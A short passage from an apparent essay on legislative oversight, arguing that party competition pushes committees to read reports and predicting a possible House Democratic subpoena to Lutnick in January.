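Someone still has to make sure that the committee reads the reports. Party competition partly solves this problem, because the opposition gains by exposing what the government would prefer to hide, and the government gains by exposing false accusations. Citizens then only need to notice the dispute, which takes much less than ten minutes. House Democrats will give this arrangement an early test if they send Lutnick the same four questions in January and back them with a subpoena.
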